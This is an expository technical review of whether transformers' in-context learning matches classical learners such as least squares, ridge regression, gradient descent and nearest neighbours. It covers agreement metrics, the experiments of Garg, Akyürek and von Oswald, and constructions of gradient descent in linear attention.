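# Does in-context learning fit a simple model? Comparisons with least squares, logistic regression and small neural networks

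## In-context learning, the simple models it is compared with, and how a match is measured

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to pick up a task from examples in its input and apply it to a new case, without any change to the model's weights. It drew attention in 2020 with OpenAI's large language model GPT-3. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the French-to-English prompt "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", which the model completes with "dog". The prompt contains no instruction to translate, so the model has only the two completed pairs and what it retains from training.

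The same format works for numbers. Suppose a prompt gives the output 2 for the input (1, 0) and the output 1 for the input (1, 1), then stops at the input (0, 1). The two complete pairs are the *prompt examples* and the last input is the *query*. A statistician would treat the examples as a tiny training set, fit a line or a similar model to them, and use it to predict the query's output. One hypothesis about in-context learning is that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, does much the same while it processes the prompt. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) describes early work that connected in-context learning to gradient descent, least squares and ridge regression, all common ways to fit a linear model.

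*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) describes in-context learning as a two-step process in which the transformer fits a predictor to the prompt examples, then applies that predictor to the query. In one sense this is true of any transformer, because when the examples are held fixed, its outputs are some function of the query, whatever happens inside. To be more than trivially true, the hypothesis must name a particular *classical learner*, meaning a standard method fitted to the prompt examples alone, and claim that the transformer's function is the one this learner would produce from the same examples.

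### Two kinds of transformer

Researchers have tested the hypothesis on two kinds of model. One is a *purpose-trained transformer*, which learns from scratch on synthetic tasks of one kind and never sees text. Garg and colleagues drew a random function and random inputs, computed the outputs, and trained a network with 9.5 million weights to predict each output from the input-output pairs before it, using new functions at every training step. Because they chose the *task distribution* (the distribution from which the functions and inputs come), they could identify the best possible predictor for it. They could also inspect every weight.

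A *prompted language model* has learned from ordinary text and receives the examples as text. For example, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a whole table of training data and all the test rows in one message, with no tools or code execution. For a prompted language model, nobody can write down the task distribution, and outsiders usually cannot see the weights. The model may also know things that the examples do not contain, such as what a hostile film review sounds like, or even the dataset itself. A classical learner fitted to ten examples has no such knowledge. People often cite results about purpose-trained transformers and language models together, but applying the former to the latter requires further evidence.

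Only a little of the transformer's machinery matters for what follows. The network splits its input into *tokens*, which for text are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the purpose-trained case there is no text to split: in the set-up of Garg and colleagues each input and each output enters as a vector of its own, with zeros padding the single output number to the right length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The first, *attention*, computes for every position $i$ a weighted sum over that position and the earlier ones:

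$$a_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,V h_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big((Qh_i)^\top (Kh_j)\big)}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp\big((Qh_i)^\top (Kh_l)\big)}$$

Here $h_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are matrices learned in training. Real models run several such sums in parallel. The second part, a *feed-forward* network, transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds the results of both parts to the vector already there.

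Information from the examples can therefore reach the query's position only through attention. The matrices stay fixed when the prompt changes, but the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ change, so a network with frozen parameters can respond differently to different examples. Several classical learners also predict by a weighted sum over examples. Proofs that an attention layer can carry out gradient descent start from this resemblance.

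### The classical learners

The prompt contains $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, where each $x_i$ is a vector of $d$ numbers. The matrix $X$ holds the inputs as rows, and the vector $y$ holds the outputs. A linear model with weights $w$ predicts $w^\top x$ for an input $x$.

**Least squares** chooses the weights that minimise the total squared error $\sum_i (w^\top x_i-y_i)^2$. If the examples pin the weights down, the solution is

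$$w_{\text{LS}}=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

With fewer examples than dimensions, infinitely many weight vectors fit the examples exactly. The convention is to take the shortest one, which is $X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}y$ when the inputs are linearly independent.

**Ridge regression** adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the squared error, which pulls the weights towards zero and keeps the fit from chasing noise:

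$$w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

**One step of gradient descent** does not solve the problem, it only moves towards the solution. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, use the loss $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (w^\top x_i-y_i)^2$, halved and averaged over the examples. Starting from zero weights, one step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

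$$w_{\text{GD}}=\frac{\eta}{n}X^\top y,\qquad\text{so the prediction is}\qquad \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}).$$

The prediction is a sum of the example outputs, each weighted by the inner product of its input with the query.

These three learners are closely related. As the ridge penalty shrinks to zero, ridge regression becomes least squares. As the penalty grows, the ridge weights approach $X^\top y/\lambda$, which points in the same direction as a single gradient step from zero. Gradient descent from zero, with a small enough learning rate and enough steps, converges to the least-squares solution with the smallest norm. A transformer whose predictions fall between those of two learners may therefore match a single learner with an intermediate penalty or number of steps, rather than a mixture of two algorithms.

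**Logistic regression** is the counterpart for two classes, labelled 0 and 1. It turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability,

$$P(y=1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top x+b)}},$$

and chooses $w$ and $b$ to make the observed labels as probable as possible. No closed formula exists for the answer, so software finds it step by step. When a straight boundary separates the two classes perfectly, as often happens with a handful of examples, the best weights run off to infinity unless a penalty or an early stop holds them back. Two logistic regressions on the same prompt can thus differ through settings that have nothing to do with the data.

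A **two-layer network** puts one hidden layer between input and output:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\max(0,\;w_j^\top x).$$

Each of the $m$ hidden units computes a weighted sum and replaces negative values with zero. Garg and colleagues used 100 such units. Gradient descent fits all the $a_j$ and $w_j$ together, and the result depends on the random starting weights, the learning rate and the stopping point. Fitting a two-layer network to a given prompt can therefore produce many different answers, whereas least squares produces one.

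The last two learners need no weights of this sort. **Nearest neighbours** finds the $k$ examples closest to the query and averages their outputs, or takes a majority vote if the outputs are classes. Some versions count closer examples more heavily. A **Gaussian process** starts from a function called the kernel, which specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs are assumed to be correlated, usually more strongly the closer the inputs are. The kernel's length scale sets how far the influence of an example reaches. The method then averages over all functions, weighting each by its probability given the examples. With a short length scale, its predictions follow the closest examples, much like those of nearest neighbours, and with a long one they form smooth surfaces. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) compares language models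 with both methods. Gaussian process regression gives the lowest error one could reasonably expect, and the single nearest neighbour gives the error of a model that only repeats the output of the closest input it has seen.

### One prompt, four predictions

The small numerical prompt from above is enough to tell four of these learners apart. It has the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) with outputs 2 and 1, so that

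$$X^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^\top y=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Least squares must satisfy $w_1=2$ and $w_1+w_2=1$, so $w=(2,-1)$. Ridge regression with penalty 1 adds 1 to each diagonal entry of $X^\top X$, which gives $w=(1,0)$. One gradient step with rate 1 halves $X^\top y$, because there are two examples, and gives $w=(1.5,\,0.5)$. The nearest neighbour of the query (0, 1) is (1, 1), at distance 1, while (1, 0) is at distance $\sqrt2$.

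| Learner | Weights | Prediction at (0, 1) | Prediction at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (2, −1) | −1 | 1 |
| Ridge regression, penalty 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| One gradient step, rate 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Nearest neighbour | none | 1 | 1 |

All four simple models give different answers at the query (0, 1), so a transformer's answer there would help show which one it resembles. At (1, 1), three of the four give the answer 1, so a transformer that answered 1 would match all three. The strength of a match as evidence therefore depends on which queries were tested.

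The result of the gradient step also depends on how the loss is defined. Without the halving and averaging, the same learning rate of 1 gives the weights (6, 2) and a prediction of 2 at (0, 1). The learning rate and the penalty are adjustable, and a match with the transformer is weaker evidence if a researcher tuned them to produce it than if they were fixed beforehand.

### Four kinds of match

The weakest kind of match is *equal error*, meaning that the transformer and the classical learner have the same average error over many prompts. This test compares only two averages, so it can miss differences between individual predictions. For example, if the true output is 0, predictions of 1 and −1 have the same squared error.

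A stronger kind is *equal predictions, query by query*. It ignores the truth and asks how far apart the two outputs are. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, define the *squared prediction difference* between two learners $A$ and $B$ as

$$\text{SPD}(A,B)=\mathbb{E}\big[(A(D)(x')-B(D)(x'))^2\big],$$

where $D$ is a random set of prompt examples, $A(D)$ is the predictor that $A$ makes from it, and $x'$ is a random query. For the predictions 1 and −1 the difference is 4, although the errors are identical. With classes in place of numbers, the simplest measure is the share of queries on which both give the same label. Garnelo and Czarnecki, for example, had the language model label a 20-by-20 grid of points and compared the resulting map with those of classical classifiers.

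Next comes a match in *implied weights*. A transformer given a prompt does not hand over a vector $w$, but one can recover the linear rule that comes closest to its behaviour. Akyürek and colleagues keep the examples fixed, collect predictions at many queries, and fit a linear model to those predictions:

$$\hat w_A=\arg\min_w\sum_i\big(A(D)(x_i')-w^\top x_i'\big)^2.$$

The *implied weight difference* is the average of $\lVert\hat w_A-\hat w_B\rVert^2$ over many prompts. In the worked example, it is $1^2+1^2=2$ between least squares and ridge regression. For two exactly linear learners and queries from a standard normal distribution, it equals the squared prediction difference, so computing both adds no information. The weights help predict what a learner would do on untested inputs, because they determine its prediction at every input. This works only if the transformer is close to linear,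 since a curved function can have the same closest linear rule as least squares and still predict differently.

Even if two models agreed on every possible query, they could be using different procedures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) argue in *Beyond accuracy* that similar outputs are necessary but not sufficient evidence of a shared strategy. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which are different algorithms but always return the same list. Similarly, in linear regression, inverting a matrix and taking a great many gradient steps lead to the same weights.

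The strongest of the four kinds therefore involves looking inside the network for *shared intermediate quantities*, which are numbers the classical algorithm has to compute to reach the answer. In the worked example, $X^\top y=(3,1)$ is such a quantity. Akyürek and colleagues looked for it, and for the least-squares weights, with a *probe*. They froze the transformer and trained a small separate model to recover the quantity from the transformer's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but the network may not use it. Switching off parts of the network gives better evidence of what it uses. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reports that a small transformer's output stayed close to the least-squares line when all but one of its output weights were set to zero. This ties the match to an identifiable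 part of the network, but other parts contributed too, since the remaining output did not fully match the full network's.

### Why equal accuracy is weak evidence

For classifiers one can work out exactly how little equal accuracy implies. Take two classifiers that choose between two classes, each right on 90% of the queries. If they fail on the same tenth of the queries, they agree everywhere. If they fail on different tenths, they disagree on 20% of the queries and agree on 80%. In general, with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, Geirhos and colleagues give the limits

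$$|p_1+p_2-1|\;\le\;\text{agreement}\;\le\;1-|p_1-p_2|.$$

If two binary classifiers are each right on 90% of the queries and their errors are independent, they agree on $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82\%$ of the queries, where both are right or both are wrong. This agreement arises only because both classifiers are usually right.

*Cohen's kappa* is the usual correction for chance. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two unrelated sources of labels would reach if each kept its own label frequencies:

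$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that if one classifier copies the other's answer with some probability, and otherwise picks a label at random with the same frequencies, kappa equals the probability of copying. With balanced classes $p_e$ is 0.5, so the two independent 90% classifiers get $\kappa=(0.82-0.5)/0.5=0.64$, even though neither copied the other. They agree because both follow the true labels. Kappa on labels does not remove that effect, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also note in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

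Geirhos and colleagues instead apply kappa only to whether each classifier answered each query correctly. They set the chance level to the overlap expected from the two accuracies, here 0.82, so the independent pair scores 0, as it should. With three or more classes, however, this version, called *error consistency*, counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

The upper limit on agreement matters just as much when a comparison fails. A classifier with 90% accuracy and one with 70% can agree on at most 80% of the queries, however similar their methods are, and their error consistency cannot exceed 0.41. An observed agreement of 78% would therefore be close to the maximum. Low agreement between a good language model and a poor classical learner may mean only that one is more accurate than the other. For this reason, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of similarity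 measures, includes one that places the observed disagreement on a scale between the smallest and largest values that the two error rates permit.

Real data show both situations. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, gave the language model GPT-4o-mini and a nearest-neighbour classifier the same ten examples for each text. On AuTexTification, a dataset for detecting machine-written text, the classifier was right 59% of the time and the language model 58%, but the kappa between their labels was only 0.09, barely above chance agreement. On AG News, a dataset for sorting news items by topic, the accuracies were 88% and 89% and kappa was 0.87. The two did agree there, but much of that kappa could come from high accuracy alone, since two methods this accurate would have a kappa of about 0.72 if the four topics were balanced and their errors were independent.

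Small samples make all of these numbers imprecise. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true error consistency of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide after 400 queries. Ranking classical learners by how closely they match a transformer takes many more than 400 queries if their scores differ by a few hundredths.

In regression, too, the errors of two learners limit how much their predictions can differ. If their root-mean-square errors are $e_1$ and $e_2$, the root-mean-square difference between their predictions lies between $|e_1-e_2|$ and $e_1+e_2$, so when both errors are tiny, the predictions must be close. This matters most in the simplest experiment, where the outputs are an exact linear function of the inputs and the prompt holds at least as many independent examples as there are dimensions. Least squares then recovers the true function, so the squared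 prediction difference between the transformer and least squares equals the transformer's squared error, and any other method that solved the task would match the transformer equally well. Prompts with noisy outputs, or with too few examples to determine the weights, are more useful because the classical learners make different predictions on them.

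## Transformers trained on linear functions, compared with least squares

The practice of training a transformer on invented regression problems and scoring it against textbook estimators largely began with Garg and colleagues. It is hard to tell whether a language model is learning a new task from the examples or recognising one it knows from training. To separate these abilities, Garg and colleagues used invented functions, which let them make sure that every test function was new. By their definition, a model can learn a class of functions in context, up to an error of ε, if its average error on the query is at most ε when the function and inputs are drawn at random from stated distributions. The definition does not restrict how the model arrives at its predictions.

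Each prompt had its own weight vector $w$ of 20 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each input $x$ was also a vector of 20 standard normal numbers, and its output was $w^\top x$, without noise. The network had the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights. It trained for 500,000 steps on 64 prompts at a time, so training covered 32 million different functions. A full prompt held 41 input-output pairs, so one pass through it trained the network to predict an output after every number of examples from 0 to 40.

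Garg and colleagues began with easier problems, in which only 5 of the 20 input numbers were non-zero and each prompt held 11 pairs. They added one non-zero input and two pairs every 2,000 steps, so prompts reached full size after 30,000 steps. Starting with easier problems made training much faster, but in 20 dimensions a network trained on full-size prompts throughout ended up about as accurate. The standard run took seven hours on a single graphics card, which helps explain why so many groups have reused the set-up.

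### The error curve

The error is the squared difference from the true output divided by 20, so a model that always answers zero scores 1. With $k<20$ examples, the outputs determine only the part of $w$ that lies in the $k$ directions spanned by the inputs, which on average accounts for $k/20$ of its squared length. The expected error of least squares is therefore $1-k/20$, the lowest any predictor can achieve on this task distribution. It is 0.5 at 10 examples and zero at 20.

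The transformer's error stayed close to that of least squares at every prompt length. At 20 examples, where least squares becomes exact, the transformer's error was 0.02, and at 40 it was 0.0006. These are squared errors, so its predictions were typically off by about 14% of the typical size of an output at 20 examples and 2.4% at 40.

Garg and colleagues also plotted two cheaper methods, which did far worse. One was nearest neighbours. The other estimates the weights as the average of $y_ix_i$ over the examples, which is one step of gradient descent from zero with a learning rate of 1. For standard normal inputs in $d$ dimensions, the expected error of this estimate is

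$$\frac{d+1}{k},$$

which comes to 0.53 at 40 examples. Choosing the best learning rate for that prompt length lowers it to $(d+1)/(k+d+1)$, or 0.34. Whatever the transformer computes, then, it is much more accurate than a single plain gradient step.

There are different views on what the remaining error of 0.0006 means. Garg and colleagues trained networks with 0.2, 1.2 and 9.5 million weights on problems with 10 to 50 dimensions, and found that the error fell with the size of the network and rose with the dimension. This looks like an approximation that improves with capacity. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) tested how far the improvement goes by training transformers with up to 64 layers on small, noiseless problems with 5 dimensions and 20 examples. The mean squared error levelled off at around $10^{-8}$,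 with very little difference between 32 and 64 layers, while ordinary gradient descent kept improving until it reached the limit of the computer's arithmetic, almost a million times lower. They conclude that the transformers had not learned gradient descent or any other standard numerical algorithm. Such algorithms depend on accurate multiplication, and they also prove that a single layer of standard attention with one head cannot exactly square its inputs.

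Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, offer a milder explanation for a similar slowdown in the last layers of their network. Once the error is tiny, training does little to make those layers reduce it further. The two explanations are compatible. Either way, the transformer agrees with least squares to a few significant digits, which is enough to compare it with other learners but not to call it a working least-squares routine.

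### Could stored weight vectors explain the result?

Garg and colleagues rule out the possibility that the network, which has millions of weights, stored its training prompts and looked up the closest one. Forty inputs of 20 numbers each make a point in an 800-dimensional space, so the chance that a test prompt resembles any training prompt is negligible. It is harder to rule out that the network stored the weight vectors of its training functions, because there were 32 million of them and it would only have to find one close to the true $w$.

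To see how well this could work, they calculated the error of an ideal memoriser, one that always picks the stored vector $\hat w$ closest to the true one. Its normalised error on a random query is

$$\frac{\lVert \hat w-w\rVert^2}{20}.$$

They drew 32 million random vectors, found the one that best matched each of 500 new test vectors, and repeated the procedure 20 times. The average error was 0.216, because in 20 dimensions even the nearest of 32 million points is usually far away. The transformer's error at 40 examples was several hundred times smaller.

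Garg and colleagues strengthened the case with a second experiment, in which they trained another network on prompts that used only 10,000 different weight vectors, with fresh inputs each time. The best of 10,000 stored vectors would give an error of about 0.5 on a new function, yet this network's error was close to that of the network trained on 32 million. It learned a method that worked on new functions even though memorising the vectors would have been enough during training, where a single noiseless example identifies which of the 10,000 produced it.

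The calculation covers only a network that picks one stored vector. A network could also combine several stored vectors to suit the examples, but finding the right combination is itself a regression problem, so such a network would still mostly be working out its answer from the examples. The argument shows that the transformer computes something new from the examples, but not what that computation is.

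### The function behind the predictions

Garg and colleagues also held the examples fixed and treated the transformer's output as a function of the query. If a learner predicts $\hat w^\top x$, the gradient of its prediction with respect to the query $x$ is $\hat w$. A transformer's output is differentiable, so they could compute this gradient directly and compare its direction with that of the true weights.

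Averaged over 1,280 prompts, the two directions were almost identical once the prompt held at least 20 examples. With fewer examples no method can recover $w$, so they compared the gradient with the projection of $w$ onto the directions spanned by the example inputs. Here the alignment was almost perfect for every number of examples. This second result is the more interesting one, because the projection is exactly the shortest weight vector that fits the examples:

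$$X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y = X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}Xw.$$

The gradient test was therefore also a test of whether the transformer resolves an ambiguous prompt the way least squares does.

The test was incomplete because comparing directions ignores length. A learner whose weights were all half as large as those of least squares would have passed. With a single example, ridge regression's weights point in the same direction as those of least squares, whatever the penalty. The gradient also describes the function only near one query. To test the function farther away, Garg and colleagues moved the query along a random line for three prompts. The predictions followed the true or projected function as long as the query's length was typical of training.

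When the input has one dimension, a graph can show the whole fitted function. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) plots a trained transformer's output against the least-squares line for a prompt of 50 examples, and the two agree closely.

Of the four kinds of match, Garg and colleagues established equal error and part of a match in implied weights. They did not measure how far the transformer's predictions were from those of least squares, and they did not look for intermediate quantities inside the network. Their linear experiments also did not include ridge regression, which is much harder to distinguish from least squares than nearest neighbours is. They tested prompts unlike those in training, and the match was often but not always good.

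Researchers disagree about how much a low error on familiar prompts proves. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) report transformers with near-zero average error on the training distribution. But based on how the predictions failed on larger values, they argue that none of the models actually found the slope and intercept of the line $f(x)=ax+b$.

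### Why short prompts reveal more

Prompts with fewer examples than dimensions are useful for distinguishing learners, because many linear functions fit the examples and different learners can therefore make different predictions.

If the small prompt used earlier contained only its first example, the input (1, 0) with output 2, every weight vector of the form $(2,c)$ would fit it exactly. The prediction for the query (0, 1) would be $c$, which could be any number. Least squares gives the shortest of these vectors, so it predicts 0. A learner that preferred equal weights would predict 2, which is just as consistent with the prompt.

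Two learners can fit the same examples exactly and still make very different predictions. Suppose a learner fits 10 examples in 20 dimensions exactly, but draws its weights in the 10 undetermined directions at random from the distribution that produced the true weights. Its expected error is 1, compared with 0.5 for least squares, and the expected squared difference between their predictions is 0.5 on the same scale. With 20 examples, the two learners are identical.

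Error alone is also more informative than usual on short prompts. Least squares is the best possible predictor on these prompts, and a learner's excess error over the best predictor equals the average squared distance between their outputs. The error curve of Garg and colleagues below 20 examples therefore already implied that the transformer's predictions were close to those of least squares, though it could not show whether some slightly different learner matched the transformer even more closely.

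### Measuring agreement query by query

Akyürek and colleagues studied that question using the squared prediction difference and the implied weight difference. They followed the training recipe of Garg and colleagues, but with 8 dimensions instead of 20. Each prompt had 40 pairs. They searched over depth, width and number of attention heads, and the network with the lowest validation error had 16 layers.

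They compared the transformer with a longer list of classical learners: least squares, ridge regression, two versions of three nearest neighbours, one step of gradient descent on all the examples together, and one pass of *stochastic gradient descent*, which updates the weights after each example in turn. On noiseless prompts, least squares matched the transformer best. The squared difference between the two sets of predictions, divided by the dimension, was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The other learners were clearly further away, nearest neighbours most of all. With fewer than 8 examples, more than one linear function fits the prompt, and the transformer's predictions still followed the one with the shortest weight vector.

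Akyürek and colleagues fixed the gradient methods' learning rates at values between 0.01 and 0.03, although the best rate for a single step depends on the number of examples. This may have put those methods at a disadvantage, but a single step does worse than least squares even at the best rate. By the formula above, its expected error at 8 examples is then 9/17, or 0.53, while least squares has none. Taking many steps would lead to the least-squares solution.

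The implied weights gave the same ranking, which adds little independent evidence when the queries are standard normal.

### Noise changes the best match

Akyürek and colleagues then added random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the outputs in the training data and drew the true weights with variance $\tau^2$. Here, ridge regression with a penalty of $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ has the lowest expected error. If the transformer had learned least squares, it would keep matching least squares as the noise grew, but if it had adapted to its training distribution, the ridge penalty that best fits its predictions should rise with the noise.

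The table gives the squared prediction difference between the transformer and each of five learners, divided by the dimension and averaged over prompts with too few examples to determine the weights. Values are in units of $10^{-5}$, and each column is for one noise ratio $\sigma^2/\tau^2$.

| Learner | Ratio 0 | Ratio 1/16 | Ratio 1/9 | Ratio 1/4 | Ratio 4/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | **1.25** | 13.4 | 39.6 | 151 | 413 |
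| Ridge, penalty 1/16 | 11.0 | **3.29** | 11.2 | 82.4 | 292 |
| Ridge, penalty 1/9 | 34.9 | 9.65 | **3.86** | 45.0 | 215 |
| Ridge, penalty 1/4 | 169 | 86.4 | 43.9 | **3.30** | 68.1 |
| Ridge, penalty 4/9 | 483 | 309 | 221 | 75.2 | **6.10** |

In every column, the learner closest to the transformer is the one with the optimal penalty. At the highest noise ratio, least squares is 68 times further from the transformer than ridge regression with the optimal penalty is. The margin is narrowest at a ratio of 1/9, where the second-closest learner is still almost three times as far away as the closest. The noiseless column also allows a comparison between least squares and ridge regression with a small penalty, which the gradient test did not. In that column, ridge regression with a penalty of 1/9 is 28 times further from the transformer than least squares is.

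These results are much more specific evidence than equal accuracy, because they compare five closely related learners and the best-fitting one changes as predicted. However, the grid is coarse and contains only the five optimal penalties. The experiment shows that the optimal penalty fits better than the other four, but a slightly higher or lower value might have fitted better still.

In all five columns, the transformer predicted about as well as its training distribution allows. It agreed with least squares on noiseless data, where least squares is optimal, and stopped agreeing when least squares was not optimal, so "the transformer does least squares" is too narrow a description. Its accuracy doesn't identify the procedure it uses, since training for low error would push any sufficiently flexible network towards the same predictions.

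### Shallow transformers match different learners

Akyürek and colleagues returned to noiseless data and trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers, including some too small to reach the optimum. They again compared predictions on prompts with fewer examples than dimensions.

| Layers | Closest learner |
|---|---|
| 1 | One step of gradient descent, though not a close match |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
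| 8 or more | Least squares |

Ridge regression is not optimal on noiseless data, so finding the best predictor cannot explain why the networks with 2 to 4 layers resemble it. Limited capacity must have played a part. Akyürek and colleagues describe the changes as phase transitions between algorithms, and they saw a similar sequence in 16-dimensional problems when they varied the network's width (the length of its internal vectors). Predictions first came close to ridge regression at a width of 16 in 8-dimensional problems and 32 in 16-dimensional ones. These widths are smaller than the width their theoretical construction for ridge regression needs, which grows with the square of the dimension.

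The word "transition" may suggest more than the data support. As described earlier, when the penalty shrinks, ridge regression moves from the direction of one gradient step to least squares. A transformer that moved smoothly along this path as it gained layers would also be closest first to the gradient step, then to ridge regression and finally to least squares. The closest learner would change abruptly at certain depths because the comparison includes only a few points on the path. It used ridge penalties of 0.1 and 0.5, and no learner took, say, five gradient steps. The depth experiment is good evidence that shallow transformers fit the examples less completely than deep ones, but weaker evidence that they run a different algorithm.

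Akyürek and colleagues found that the transformer's predictions and implied weights matched those of least squares on prompts from the training distribution. They did not test in these comparisons whether the match holds under a distribution shift. They used probes to look for intermediate quantities that the two share, and they call those results preliminary.

Comparing the final predictions of separately trained networks also cannot show how any one network reaches its answer, so Fu and colleagues read out a prediction after each layer of a single transformer. The successive predictions approached the least-squares solution about as fast as a version of Newton's method. A middle layer made roughly as much progress as three Newton iterations, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

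## How an attention layer can carry out gradient descent, and what has been found inside trained models

A transformer whose predictions match those of a known algorithm may still compute them in a different way. Several groups have therefore written down weights that make a transformer carry out a known algorithm, then looked for those weights, or for traces of the algorithm, in trained networks. This work can support three separate claims: that a transformer can implement an algorithm, that training produces weights that implement it, and that a full transformer with softmax attention uses it to make its predictions. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third.

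### A gradient step written as attention

As shown earlier, one step of gradient descent from zero weights predicts

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}).$$

The main difference from the sum that attention computes is the softmax, which exponentiates the inner products and rescales them so that they add up to 1. von Oswald and colleagues removed it. The resulting *linear attention* computes, at the query's position,

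$$a=\sum_j \big((Qh_{\text{query}})^\top (Kh_j)\big)\,Vh_j .$$

Each example enters as a single vector $h_j=(x_j,y_j)$, and the query enters as $(x_{\text{query}},0)$, with a zero where its output would go. Now let $Q$ and $K$ copy the input part of a vector and ignore the rest, and let $V$ copy the output part and multiply it by $\eta/n$. The sum becomes

$$a=\sum_j (x_{\text{query}}^\top x_j)\,\frac{\eta}{n}\,y_j ,$$

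which is the prediction after one gradient step. The query's own term vanishes because its output slot holds zero.

The small prompt used earlier had the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) with outputs 2 and 1, and the query (0, 1). The inputs' inner products with the query are 0 and 1, so with a learning rate of 1 the layer computes $\tfrac12(2\cdot 0+1\cdot 1)=0.5$, the same prediction as the gradient step. The layer computes this prediction directly from the inner products, without computing the weights (1.5, 0.5).

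Each additional gradient step takes another layer. In the full construction, $V$ has a minus sign and the layer updates the examples as well as the query. After one layer, each example's output slot holds its residual, which is the output minus the prediction after the first step. Here the outputs 2 and 1 become 0.5 and −1. A second layer with the same matrices takes a step on these residuals and changes the query's prediction by $\tfrac12(0.5\cdot 0-1\cdot 1)=-0.5$, from 0.5 to 0. Two ordinary gradient steps give the weights (1.25, 0) and the same prediction. With further layers, the prediction would approach −1, the least-squares answer.

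This construction proves that linear attention can implement gradient descent. Unlike the construction, a GPT-2-style network has a softmax, receives inputs and outputs as separate vectors, and does not let examples attend to later ones.

### What training finds in a single linear layer

von Oswald and colleagues then trained single linear attention layers to see whether they would end up with these weights. Each prompt had 10 noiseless examples in 10 dimensions, with inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For comparison, they built a layer from the formula above and tuned its learning rate on 10,000 tasks.

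On 10,000 new tasks, the trained and constructed layers had the same loss and nearly the same predictions. The gradients of their predictions with respect to the query, which are the weights of the linear rules they apply, were almost perfectly aligned. When the test inputs were larger than those in training, their losses rose together. Both layers diverged when von Oswald and colleagues applied them repeatedly, but when the researchers multiplied the updates by 0.75, both reduced the loss steadily for 50 steps.

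They also compared the weights directly. The output depends only on the combined matrices, and doubling one of them while halving the other leaves it unchanged. After a correction for this scaling, the trained matrices looked the same as the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. This is much stronger evidence than agreement between outputs because it identifies the computation itself.

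The result is less surprising given that gradient descent is only the best of the small family of methods a single linear attention layer can implement. The layer's output is a sum of products of the prompt's entries, so it cannot invert a matrix or divide by anything that depends on the examples.

### Proofs that training reaches a gradient step

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) established that for Gaussian inputs, no single linear attention layer has a lower expected loss than one that takes a gradient step. An optimum may still be out of reach for training, which can get stuck elsewhere. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, closed this gap for an idealised version of training with infinitely many prompts and infinitely small steps. They proved that training converges to a layer that predicts

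$$\hat y = x_{\text{query}}^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M y_i x_i\Big),\qquad \Gamma=\Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}I ,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $N$ is the number of examples in a training prompt and $M$ is the number in the test prompt. The part in brackets is the plain gradient step. The matrix $\Gamma^{-1}$, called a *preconditioner*, corrects for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others.

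Least squares makes a similar correction using the inverse of the prompt's own covariance, whereas the trained layer's correction is stored in its weights. If the inputs in a long test prompt are twice as large as in training, the layer's prediction is four times too large, while least squares is unaffected. Zhang and colleagues also showed that training on prompts with varied covariances does not solve this, because one stored matrix cannot suit them all.

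For standard normal inputs in $d$ dimensions, $\Gamma^{-1}$ is the number $N/(N+d+1)$, the best learning rate for a prompt of length $N$. With 20 dimensions and 40 training examples, it is 0.66. The layer keeps this rate however many examples it later receives, so even with an endless prompt it would predict only 66% of the true output, leaving a squared error of about 12% of the output's variance. This is good evidence that a single linear layer learns to do gradient descent and not least squares.

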